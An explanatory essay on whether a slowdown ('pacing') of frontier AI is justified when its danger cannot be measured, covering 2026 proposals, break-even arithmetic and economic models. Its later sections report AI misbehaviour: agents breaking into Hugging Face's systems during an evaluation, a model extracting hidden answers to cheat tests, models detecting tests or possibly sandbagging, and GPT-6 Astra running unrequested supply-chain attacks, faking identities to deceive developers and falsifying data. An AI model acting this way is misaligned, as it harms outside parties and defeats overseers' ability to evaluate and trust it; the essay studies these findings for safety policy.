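# Whether frontier AI can be slowed by a few months without a way to measure the danger

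## What a slowdown of a few months is, and what measuring the danger would mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A slowdown, which its advocates usually call "pacing", deliberately delays the arrival of those stronger models without stopping development for good. During 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, publicly supported pacing, and some 1,200 employees of AI companies asked for the means to do it. Most of the delays under discussion range from a few weeks to a year or two.

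A slowdown is meant to reduce the danger from more capable AI. Danger here means the probability and size of severe harm, chiefly from people losing control of AI systems or somebody using one to kill a great many people. There is no agreed method for measuring it. Some people conclude that governments therefore cannot justify a slowdown, choose its length, enforce it or know when to end it. Whether they are right depends on which parts of a slowdown need such a measure, which is easier to judge with some idea of how developers build frontier models.

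### How developers build a frontier model

In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs a vast body of text and other data through the model on many thousands of specialised chips, while an automatic procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the data well. This is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and it gives the model its basic abilities. In post-training, the developer then refines the model for particular tasks and lets it use more computing power when it produces an answer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes a growing share of recent improvement to this later stage, though larger pretraining runs still help.

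A larger body of research supports the training runs. Staff test new algorithms, generate and filter data, and run existing models to help with both. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) groups all this with training as capabilities research. In the paper's illustrative breakdown, which does not describe any real company, capabilities research takes up 64% of a developer's compute (the specialised chips and their running time), compared with 19% for serving customers and 4% for research that does not make models more capable.

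ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* observes that AI research is mostly software work. A model that writes good code can therefore help build its own successor. Anthropic's model Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its codebase, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress is eight times faster, but a better model still shortens the work on the next one, which shortens the work on the one after that.

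This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it comes in degrees. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who puts mundane help, such as writing code to filter data, at one end. At the other end he puts a model that builds its successor, which builds its own, with no human intervention or understanding. He says AI cannot yet do the latter but may be able to soon.

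If the loop does speed up, each month will bring more progress than the one before. Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that passing a bill may then take longer than a generation of models lasts, and that a regulator who receives quarterly reports may miss a great deal between reports.

### What counts as a slowdown

*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a stated capability level come into existence in a given jurisdiction. The definition applies even to a model that its developer never releases.

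A pause, unlike a slowdown, is a complete stop of some defined piece of work for a limited time. It may slow progress, or hardly affect it. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the pretraining of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, into January. UA.News reported that smaller-scale research continued. Lifland and his colleagues ran the six-week postponement through their model of AI progress and found that dangerous capabilities would arrive two or three days later at the median, a figure Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new model in its own AI research. In the same model of AI progress, this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if the company kept to it throughout. These estimates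 come from one group's modelling, and their details deserve little trust. But the gap between six weeks and three days is large enough to show that the length of a pause is a poor guide to the size of the slowdown.

Many advocates of pacing reject a general pause. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Leicht objects that a country that halts will later have to resume from a worse position.

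A delayed release is also not a slowdown. If companies keep building new models and only wait longer to release them, capabilities grow as fast as before, which is why ChinaTalk does not count such a delay as pacing. The distinction matters because some of the danger arises before release. A longer wait before release would not have prevented the July 2026 incident in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened during an internal evaluation, and one of the models involved was unreleased, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

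Ordinary safety regulation requires tests, safeguards or incident reports, whatever the speed of progress. Leicht points out that one can want strict standards with no limit on speed, or a limit on speed with few standards, so that defenders have time to catch up by themselves. What he calls safety gates combine the two by allowing development to continue only after a model has met some standard. Amodei's version of pacing leans towards gates, since he wants companies to take adequate time to safeguard their models and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The choice matters for measurement because somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough to pass a gate, whereas a plain speed limit requires no such judgement.

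### Inputs, capability, speed and danger

Much of the argument about slowdowns conflates four quantities. Inputs are the resources used in research, above all compute. Capability is what a finished model can do. The speed of progress is how quickly capability rises. Danger is the probability and size of the severe harm that may result.

Suppose a company finishes one model in January and a better one in July. Inspectors read its logs and find that the July model took twice as many chip-hours. They give both models the same tests and combine each model's results into a single score, as the research group Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index. The January model scores 150 and the July model scores 158, so the speed is sixteen points a year. The inspectors have now measured the inputs, the capability and the speed, but they still cannot say how much more likely the July model is to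 cause a catastrophe. Its higher score may partly reflect a new skill at breaking into computers. Or it may be safer than the January model, because the company trained it to follow its instructions and monitors it more closely. A competitor with the same logs and scores but poor security is much more likely to have its model stolen.

Amodei reasons in a similar way about the Hugging Face break-in. It did little damage, but he argues that a more capable group of agents with the same degree of misalignment (the same tendency to pursue aims that nobody gave them) could have done catastrophic damage. Capability can be roughly measured, but people have not agreed on a scale for misalignment. He forecasts that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months, but this is his own judgement.

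The first three quantities are also hard to define or measure exactly. Larsen and Dean concede that they cannot precisely define which compute counts as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might train models to underperform on tests, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models more often distinguish a test from real use. Still, people can investigate these problems by inspecting records and running experiments. Estimates of the danger differ far more widely. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints remarks in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described experts as split between those who see a 2–20% chance of AI destroying civilisation and those who see more than 90%. Soares is a pessimist and the summary is his own, but nobody can settle the disagreement he describes by inspecting records.

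To measure the danger, an assessor would have to estimate the chance that a specific activity causes a specific event within a set period, such as the chance that one company's operations over the next month lead to a permanent loss of human control. The estimate would have to be made in advance because, as the AI Futures Project says, counting failures afterwards is useless when a single failure is irreversible. Assessors who disagree about AI in general would also have to reach roughly the same estimate, or their estimates would only restate their disagreement. No existing assessment comes close to meeting these requirements. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, has published a risk report based on access to several companies, but it contains no quantitative estimate of risk.

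### Who proposed what in 2026

Employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They wrote that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, that competition discourages each company and country from slowing alone, and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to a count that thezvi reprinted, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement.

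The signatories agreed on the request but disagreed a good deal about what should follow. The Decoder reported that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The statement contains no estimate of the danger, and the tools its signatories found missing were for controlling the pace.

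Amodei went further in September and called for slower progress outright. Two things had persuaded him: the acceleration that he had seen since roughly the summer as AI took over more of the work of building AI, and the Hugging Face incident. He had thought a pause made little sense when others proposed one in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. Current models, he argued, are rich material for study, and "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. His plan has three steps:

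1. Companies give outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he agreed on the need to pace AI development, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

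The most concrete options came from the AI Futures Project, a week after the employees' letter. It listed four, and assumed that the US government would enforce them.

| Option | What companies must do | What an inspector must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Stop improving frontier models, for instance by using all compute to serve outside customers | How the company uses its compute |
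| Compute minimums | Use perhaps 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | How the company uses its compute; also capability, so that the government can adjust the percentages |
| Older models only | Use AI in AI research only if the model finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months | The model's age, and which uses count as AI research |
| Maximum risk | Keep estimated risk under a ceiling, for instance a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month | The danger itself |

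The group would start with the simplest option and move towards the harder ones, choosing either the second or the third. It regards the first three as imperfect proxies for risk. In its August proposal, it guessed that the fourth would be ideal if there were time to prepare and the assessors were competent. By December, Lifland was arguing against Amodei that caps on research compute were more promising than blocking models until their safety improves.

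### Why a few months

A country that slows down alone has only as much time as its lead over its rivals. Chinese models trail American ones by roughly seven months, according to the estimate ChinaTalk uses. The AI Futures Project estimates that slowing within the United States could gain "at most a year or so" if China did not follow. An international agreement might gain years, or even decades.

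The figure of a few months comes from how long one country could manage to slow down by itself, rather than from an estimate of how long the safety research will take. Advocates disagree widely about that. Amodei hopes for a year or two, which would already be hard for the United States to manage alone. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, and therefore probably a deal with China. If Lifland is right, a few months might still lower the danger but would leave much of it in place.

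### Five jobs for a measure of danger

A trustworthy measure of the danger would help with a slowdown at five points, and it would have to meet different requirements at each.

To justify a slowdown, a government would compare the danger at full speed with the danger at the slower pace, and decide whether the difference outweighs drawbacks such as later medical advances, lost revenue and a smaller lead. To set the slowdown's length, it would also need to know how much each additional month lowers the danger, for example whether six months does far more good than six weeks or barely any more.

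Enforcing the slowdown requires a different kind of number. It must apply to each company separately, and an outsider must be able to verify it even when a company with a great deal of money at stake resists. A rough estimate that persuades a legislature may be far too weak to justify a fine.

Then somebody has to decide when to end the slowdown. A measure could show that the danger had fallen to a level people accept, or that further waiting no longer reduced it. A constant error would do harm here, because an estimate that was always half the true figure would lead people to resume too early, even though it would still rank a safer plan above a riskier one.

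The last job is to show whether the slowdown worked. A year without a catastrophe would prove little, since most people might have expected one at full speed too. To credit the slowdown, an assessor would need to estimate the danger on both the path the developers took and the faster path they gave up.

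## The argument that an unmeasured danger cannot justify a slowdown

A government that orders a slowdown gives up things that people can more or less count on, such as earlier medical treatments and higher output. In return it gets a reduction in danger that nobody can measure. Critics consider this a bad bargain, or at least one that a government should not make on other people's behalf. Stated as carefully as possible, their argument runs as follows:

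1. A slowdown has real costs. It postpones the benefits of better AI and may give up part of a country's lead over its rivals.
2. A government should impose such costs only if it has good evidence that the benefits will be larger.
3. The main benefit of a slowdown is that it lowers the danger.
4. Nobody can measure the danger, with or without a slowdown, and informed people's estimates differ enormously.
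5. A government therefore has no good evidence that the benefits will be larger, and should not order a slowdown.

Somebody who finds AI terrifying could still accept this argument, which is that a government needs better evidence than fear before it restricts an industry.

Different critics make different parts of this argument. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, comes close to making all of it when it asks whether governments should halt progress over risks that are "impossible to quantify accurately". It accepts forecasts of one year, and perhaps five, but considers longer ones almost useless for policy. It also says that estimates of human extinction should start from the historical rate, which is zero. That rate is weak evidence, because only a species that has survived can calculate it. Some of the claims now in dispute also fall within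 the essay's time limit. For example, Amodei's forecast about AI agents taking over the internet extends only six to twelve months ahead.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, another essay on the same forum, defends faster AI development. It argues that nobody can predict what a decision will do over billions of years, so people should give less weight to such distant effects and more to the prosperity that AI could bring soon. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, is sceptical of legislation about new technology in general because forecasts of technology are so unreliable.

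Other prominent objections have little to do with measurement. President Trump said that slowing down would allow China to catch up, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. In PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption*, Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, dismissed much of the alarm about recursive self-improvement as hyperbole. He expects the pace to slow anyway, because developers have no economic reason to move faster than their customers can absorb.

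### Unjustified or unworkable

Critics sometimes confuse the complaint that a slowdown is not worthwhile with the complaint that nobody could carry it out. A town may have excellent reasons to want slower traffic but no way to measure a car's speed, so a speed limit there would be justified but unworkable. In a town with a camera on every corner but no reason to slow traffic, a limit would be workable but unjustified.

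TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* questions whether pacing is workable, saying it "can mean almost anything until somebody attaches a calendar to it". In September 2026 none of the companies that supported Amodei's proposal had named a model that would arrive later because of it. A commentator quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* prefers pacing to a pause, but has "no idea" how anyone would do it or measure the speed limit. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also treats the practical questions as the hard ones, especially in dealings between countries, but is somewhat more hopeful about regulation within one country.

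Better inspections would help with these problems, but showing that a slowdown is worthwhile would still require comparing its benefits with its drawbacks.

### How large the reduction has to be

The numbered argument moves from the claim that nobody can measure the danger to the claim that nobody has good evidence of a sufficient benefit. Whether this follows depends on how much benefit would be sufficient. A slowdown pays for itself if

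reduction in the probability of catastrophe × loss from a catastrophe > cost of the delay.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose that three months' delay costs a quarter of a year of the benefits of more advanced AI, and that a catastrophe would forfeit fifty years of them. The delay then breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.25 ÷ 50 = 0.005, or 0.5 percentage points. Other assumptions give other answers:

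| Delay in the benefits | If a catastrophe forfeits 20 years | 50 years | 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 0.58 points | 0.23 points | 0.06 points |
| Three months | 1.25 points | 0.5 points | 0.13 points |
| One year | 5 points | 2 points | 0.5 points |

The delay in the table is how much later the benefits arrive, which may be much less than the length of the pause. The calculation leaves out the people a catastrophe would kill and everything they value apart from AI. Including these would lower the break-even point, though accounting for a smaller lead over rivals would raise it.

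Growth forecasts provide a rough check. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) cites a forecast that AI and other automation could add between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year to American growth. If a slowdown removed that whole contribution for three months and the economy never recovered the loss, output would be roughly 0.15% to 0.9% lower from then on. The delay would break even if it reduced the probability of a catastrophe that destroyed all output by 0.15 to 0.9 percentage points, which is close to the first answer. Somebody who expects AI to add twenty points a year would need a reduction of about five points. People who expect AI to transform the economy therefore need a larger reduction to justify the delay, though they usually expect more danger too.

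The calculation depends on how much a delay would reduce the danger, not on how high the danger is. One adviser might believe that a three-month delay would cut the chance of catastrophe from 3% to 2%, and another that it would cut it from 60% to 59%. Both should support the delay, because each expects a reduction of one percentage point. A third adviser who puts the danger at 90% but thinks three months would make no difference should oppose it. A government needs good reason to believe that the reduction is at least half a percentage point, but it doesn't need to know the exact size.

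The level of danger still matters indirectly, because a delay cannot remove more danger than there is. Someone who puts the danger at 2% and believes a three-month delay would lower it by half a percentage point must believe the delay would remove a quarter of the danger, which is a lot to expect. The same reduction would require removing only 1/40 of the danger if it started at 20%, and 1/180 if it started at 90%.

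Thezvi reports that Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction or worse at around 40%, and calls this number "very approximate vibes". If he is right, the delay would have to remove one eightieth of the danger to be worthwhile. If his estimate is ten times too high, the delay would have to remove one eighth. His estimate could therefore be badly wrong without changing the decision, provided that safety research is productive enough.

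So the fact that nobody can measure the danger does not show that a slowdown is unjustified. People can have good reason to think that an action lowers a risk by some minimum amount without knowing how large the risk is. Amodei's second essay on pacing, which thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the size of the risks as something people can change through their actions. But advocates of a slowdown still have to defend a minimum reduction in risk, and they have mostly not tried. Amodei claims that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk but gives no number.

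### Where the objection survives

A delay might also increase the danger. A less careful rival could take the lead. Alignment research could stall without stronger models to study, or companies could make a sudden leap when the restrictions end. The blogger thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, accepts some controls on AI chips but argues that severe controls carry catastrophic risks of their own. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats every regulation as both reducing risk and creating some new harms.

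These possibilities make a lower bound much harder to defend. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by one point and a 30% chance that it raises it by two. On average the probability falls by only 0.1 points, well short of the required half point. An advocate must therefore show both that three months of safety research would be useful and that the harmful effects are unlikely or small. The second is easier to show for a short slowdown that leaves safety research running than for a long halt enforced by drastic means, but it cannot be assumed in either case. The effect on China is the best-studied part of the question. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' inputs would reduce the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

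The calculation is also easy to abuse. If a catastrophe counts as the loss of a billion years of benefits, a three-month delay is worthwhile as long as it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than one in four billion. Nobody can tell such a small reduction from no reduction, or from an equally small increase. The same reasoning would justify delaying almost any technology. An opponent could also use it to demand faster development, by supposing a tiny chance that advanced AI will arrive just in time to deflect an asteroid. The case for ignoring the very distant future is persuasive here, and limiting the loss to fifty years largely does that. The advocate then has to defend a reduction of one in 200, which is large enough for evidence to support or refute.

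Finally, people can see the harm from a slowdown, such as a treatment that reaches patients late, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that it prevented. A mistaken slowdown is therefore hard to correct, and the motives of those who ask for one matter more. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers do not use the newest models, so developers could save billions in training costs and sell what they already have. A slowdown might also lead to rules that hurt their cheaper competitors. Vice President JD Vance said that the companies' requests for regulation came off as "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to TechRadar. These motives do not make the danger smaller, and developers also earn a good deal from speed. But the people who know most about frontier models have money at stake either way, and outsiders have no measure against which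 to check their estimates.

Without an agreed measure of the danger, even people who share the same fears can't settle their differences. After the Hugging Face break-in, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that it was irrational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company. He acknowledged that this depended on how dangerous the situation was. thezvi, who quotes him, thought the situation was not yet that dangerous, though recent evidence had left him much less confident of this than he had been two weeks earlier.

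### What economists have worked out about regulating under ignorance

Economists have built models of how a government should treat a technology while people are still learning how harmful it is. In the model by Acemoglu and Lensman, the economy has many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster that would damage every sector using it, and some of those sectors could not switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will come, but people become more confident that it won't with every year that passes without it.

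A planner who cares about total output, minus damages, should switch a sector to the new technology when

immediate gain > chance per year that the disaster arrives × chance that the sector cannot switch back × loss if it cannot.

As confidence grows, the right-hand side shrinks. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage switch to the technology first and the others follow, so it spreads slowly at first and then faster. Private companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage.

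A technology that improves faster should often spread more slowly. The damage it can do grows with its abilities, and when the future gains are very large, a short delay in using it loses only a small part of them. The second reason assumes that the technology keeps improving during the delay, so it does not directly apply to a slowdown in AI development, which holds back the improvement itself.

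In the paper's worked example, people initially believe there is a 20% chance of a disaster. This is twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the paper also covers lesser disasters. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology cannot switch back. The best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and in almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain these numbers are.

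The model supports caution about an unmeasured danger, but gives little support to a slowdown of a few months. People in the model learn only by seeing that no disaster has happened, and with the paper's numbers, three quiet months would lower their belief in a disaster from 20% to about 19.8%. The case for a short slowdown therefore has to rest on the research people do in the time gained. Slower adoption in the model also leaves the probability of a disaster unchanged and only limits how much of the economy it hits.

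Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a case closer to AI. A company learns about a technology by scaling it up, which it cannot undo, and by waiting, which postpones the gains. It takes more risk than society would like, either because it does not bear all of the harm or because it collects an outsized share of the gains. The regulator does not know what the company has learned or how much risk it is willing to take.

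Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best result in the worst case, across everything the company might privately know or want. The regulator works out how quickly it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only public information, and sets that pace as the limit. The company may go slower without penalty but not faster, and the regulator revises the limit as new information arrives.

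The proof first shows that no rule can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own path, because the company might know nothing more than the regulator. It then shows that the speed limit never does worse than that path on average. A company that stays below the limit must think that holding back is worth the lost gains, and since it is more willing than society to take risks, holding back is worth it for society too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the rules with this guarantee, only the speed limit never gives the regulator a reason to replace it partway through, so a company gains nothing by betting that the regulator will relax it.

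They add that the results still hold if people can make the technology safer over time, and if doing so becomes harder as the technology grows. That describes the usual case for slowing AI quite well.

Even so, the paper only partly answers the measurement objection. The guarantee protects a regulator who is ignorant about the company, but the limit still depends on the regulator's initial belief about how likely the technology is to be harmful and on estimates of how large the gains and harms are. A regulator who also wanted protection against the worst case for the danger would have to ban the technology entirely, since in the harmful case every increase in scale does damage. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave the choice of limit to democratic debate.

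They also see no urgency in imposing one. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, because later, more powerful systems had done no significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They write that AI may still be some distance from warranting any policy action. Their paper is dated June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face break-in.

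### Who has to prove what

If nobody can measure the danger, whichever side bears the burden of proof will lose the argument.

*Law Proofing the Future* would place the burden of proof on those who want new rules. It argues that early legislation has hidden drawbacks, such as biased enforcement and regulators who come to serve the industry they oversee. It would instead let courts adapt general legal principles as cases arise. This approach has worked for many technologies, but courts mostly act after somebody has suffered harm, which is too late if the harm is permanent.

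The 2023 letter would place the burden of proof on developers. According to a passage that Koh and Sanguanmoo quote, people should develop powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable. This standard has the opposite defect, because without a way to measure the danger, developers may never be able to meet it, and a temporary slowdown could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

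In practice, developers get the benefit of the doubt. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether its model Astra was safe, partly because the model often detected that it was being tested. OpenAI released Astra anyway. The company's safety rules also allow it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

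Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, writes that premature rules could obstruct progress, but that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades, and waiting for it might mean tolerating high levels of risk. As a middle course, he suggests that companies adopt imperfect safety commitments early and revise them often, as they do with their products. Critics should then spend less time complaining that a commitment lacks rigour and more time checking how often a company revises it and whether it resolves the open questions.

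For a slowdown, this suggests requiring less proof when the policy has small downsides and is easy to reverse. A delay of a few months meets that standard fairly well because it ends and its downsides are limited, though the lost months cannot be recovered.

Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, apply similar reasoning to preparation. Despite "substantial uncertainty", they want the United States to take steps now that would let it slow AI research later if necessary. They favor "low-regret" steps, which would do little harm if the risks turned out to be overblown. They concede that it is still unclear how much automation is speeding up AI progress. But they cite a simple forecast by METR in which AI systems take over more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and they think the right trade-offs may be very different by then. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi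 quotes, likewise sees "little to lose, and much to gain" from having the means to pace AI.

The break-even calculation shows why preparation is easier to defend than a slowdown. If preparing meant losing the equivalent of one day of AI's benefits, and a catastrophe would still forfeit fifty years of them, preparation would need to lower the chance of catastrophe by about one in 18,000 to break even. That figure has to allow for the possibility that the new powers are never used, and for their misuse. A government that can slow AI research may do so for bad reasons, which thezvi agrees is a legitimate worry. A government that has prepared also still faces the original question of whether to slow down.

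### The opposite conclusion from the same premise

Some people think that not knowing how to measure the danger is a reason for governments to act sooner and more strictly. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which they expect could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. All four authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field.

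The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They take this as a reason to set the limit low, because a limit that is too high could be disastrous. It would forbid new training runs on the scale of models that already existed when they wrote. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴.

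They argue for starting early for similar reasons. Progress is erratic, and a treaty would become much harder to verify if AI began to improve itself rapidly, or if the necessary chips spread to more places and came from more suppliers. A government that waits for clear evidence of danger might no longer be able to check what anyone else is doing.

Both arguments rest on the idea that setting the limit too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low. If the limit is too low, people can raise it later and recover most of what they have missed, but if it is too high they may not get another chance. This is a good reason to lean towards caution, but it doesn't determine how low the limit should be, since the same reasoning would support a limit of 10²³ operations, or 10²². Some harms of a low limit are also hard to undo. Scher and colleagues list authoritarian abuse and the loss of America's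 technological lead among the treaty's drawbacks. They judge these less serious than the risks of racing ahead, which means comparing one unmeasured danger with another.

They also rely on an estimate of the level of danger. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and that accepting such a chance would be wholly inconsistent with how people treat nuclear power and other hazards. This will not persuade critics who reject such estimates, and the case for the treaty depends on the estimate far more than the case for a short slowdown does. If a catastrophe would forfeit fifty years of benefits, a twenty-year halt would have to lower its probability by 40 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is impossible for anyone who puts it at 10%. If it would forfeit two hundred years, the halt would have to lower the probability by ten points, and so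 remove the danger entirely.

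## Why the danger is hard to measure

Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor meltdown even though few have happened. They know how often pumps, valves and power supplies fail, work out which combinations of failures would damage the core, and multiply the probabilities. Somebody could try to estimate the danger from a frontier AI model the same way, but they would need to know what the model can do, what it tends to do without being asked, how exposed the world is to such behaviour, and how often safeguards stop it. For deliberate misuse, they would also need to know how many people would try.

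Errors multiply along such a chain. If the highest plausible value of each of the four factors is only three times the lowest, the highest plausible answer is 81 times the lowest. The factors also affect one another in a way that reactor parts mostly don't. A more capable model may also be better at getting round its safeguards, or at noticing that somebody is testing it.

### What a model can do

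Capability is the factor people measure best. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is how long a person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time, not how long the model can keep running.

When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. If METR counted such attempts as failures, as it usually does, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it counted them as successes, the horizon was more than 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with an interval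 of 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five working years).

METR regards estimates above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it considered none of these three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but had to rely on the long-term trend and on other test scores shared by OpenAI. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could put the horizon between 75 and 350 minutes.

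Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, while limited evaluation budgets make it look less capable. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that letting models use more compute during a test changes their measured capability and even how fast frontier capabilities appear to advance. Because test errors go in both directions, an assessor can't correct for them by adding a safety margin in one direction.

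AISI has also had trouble predicting its own results. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to break it. In December AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 completed runs, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, whereas Sol failed every time. A typical successful run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. AISI thinks the models can probably do more than these results show.

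Three months earlier, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside tester Irregular, had reported that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two results may be compatible, because AISI had switched off some Windows protections that did not work well in its simulation, and a set-up error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But anyone who had treated the September result as a lasting limit would have been poorly prepared for the December one. A failed test shows only that the model failed with a particular budget, set of tools and target.

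### What a model tends to do

A model that can break into a network is much more dangerous if it does so uninvited. AISI therefore based a test on real cases in which AI agents had attacked software projects without permission. It gave models a difficult hacking exercise in a simulated environment, where internet access seemed to be available by accident and earlier attempts had failed. The models could not reach any real systems. AISI counted how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack, which means inserting malicious code into software that other people rely on.

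GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). In some runs Astra created fake identities to deceive the developers. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. The attack rates are for the model without one of its main safeguards, because AISI had switched off the filters that normally block harmful hacking.

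Astra's rate of this behaviour varies widely between tests, so 29.2% is not a fixed property of the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published when the model was released, reports earlier AISI results in which Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When AISI worded the exercise to rule out internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 in 500, or 0.4%. To predict how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, an assessor would need to know how often users give it frustrating tasks with vague limits and a way around them, which no test of the model can measure.

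Other tests do not even agree on which model behaves worse.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Completes an unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Tries to get round a warning or barrier in an office task (OpenAI) | 64% | 19% |
| Attacks a planted decoy during a nearly impossible hacking task (OpenAI) | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsifies data in a simulated research task (Apollo Research) | 36% | 0.17% |
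| Severe misbehaviour in simulated versions of real coding tasks (OpenAI) | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra does better than Sol on four of these tests and much worse on the one AISI built from real incidents. OpenAI concludes that Astra is the better-aligned model, which may be true on average. Someone mainly worried about agents attacking outsiders could reasonably conclude that Sol is better aligned.

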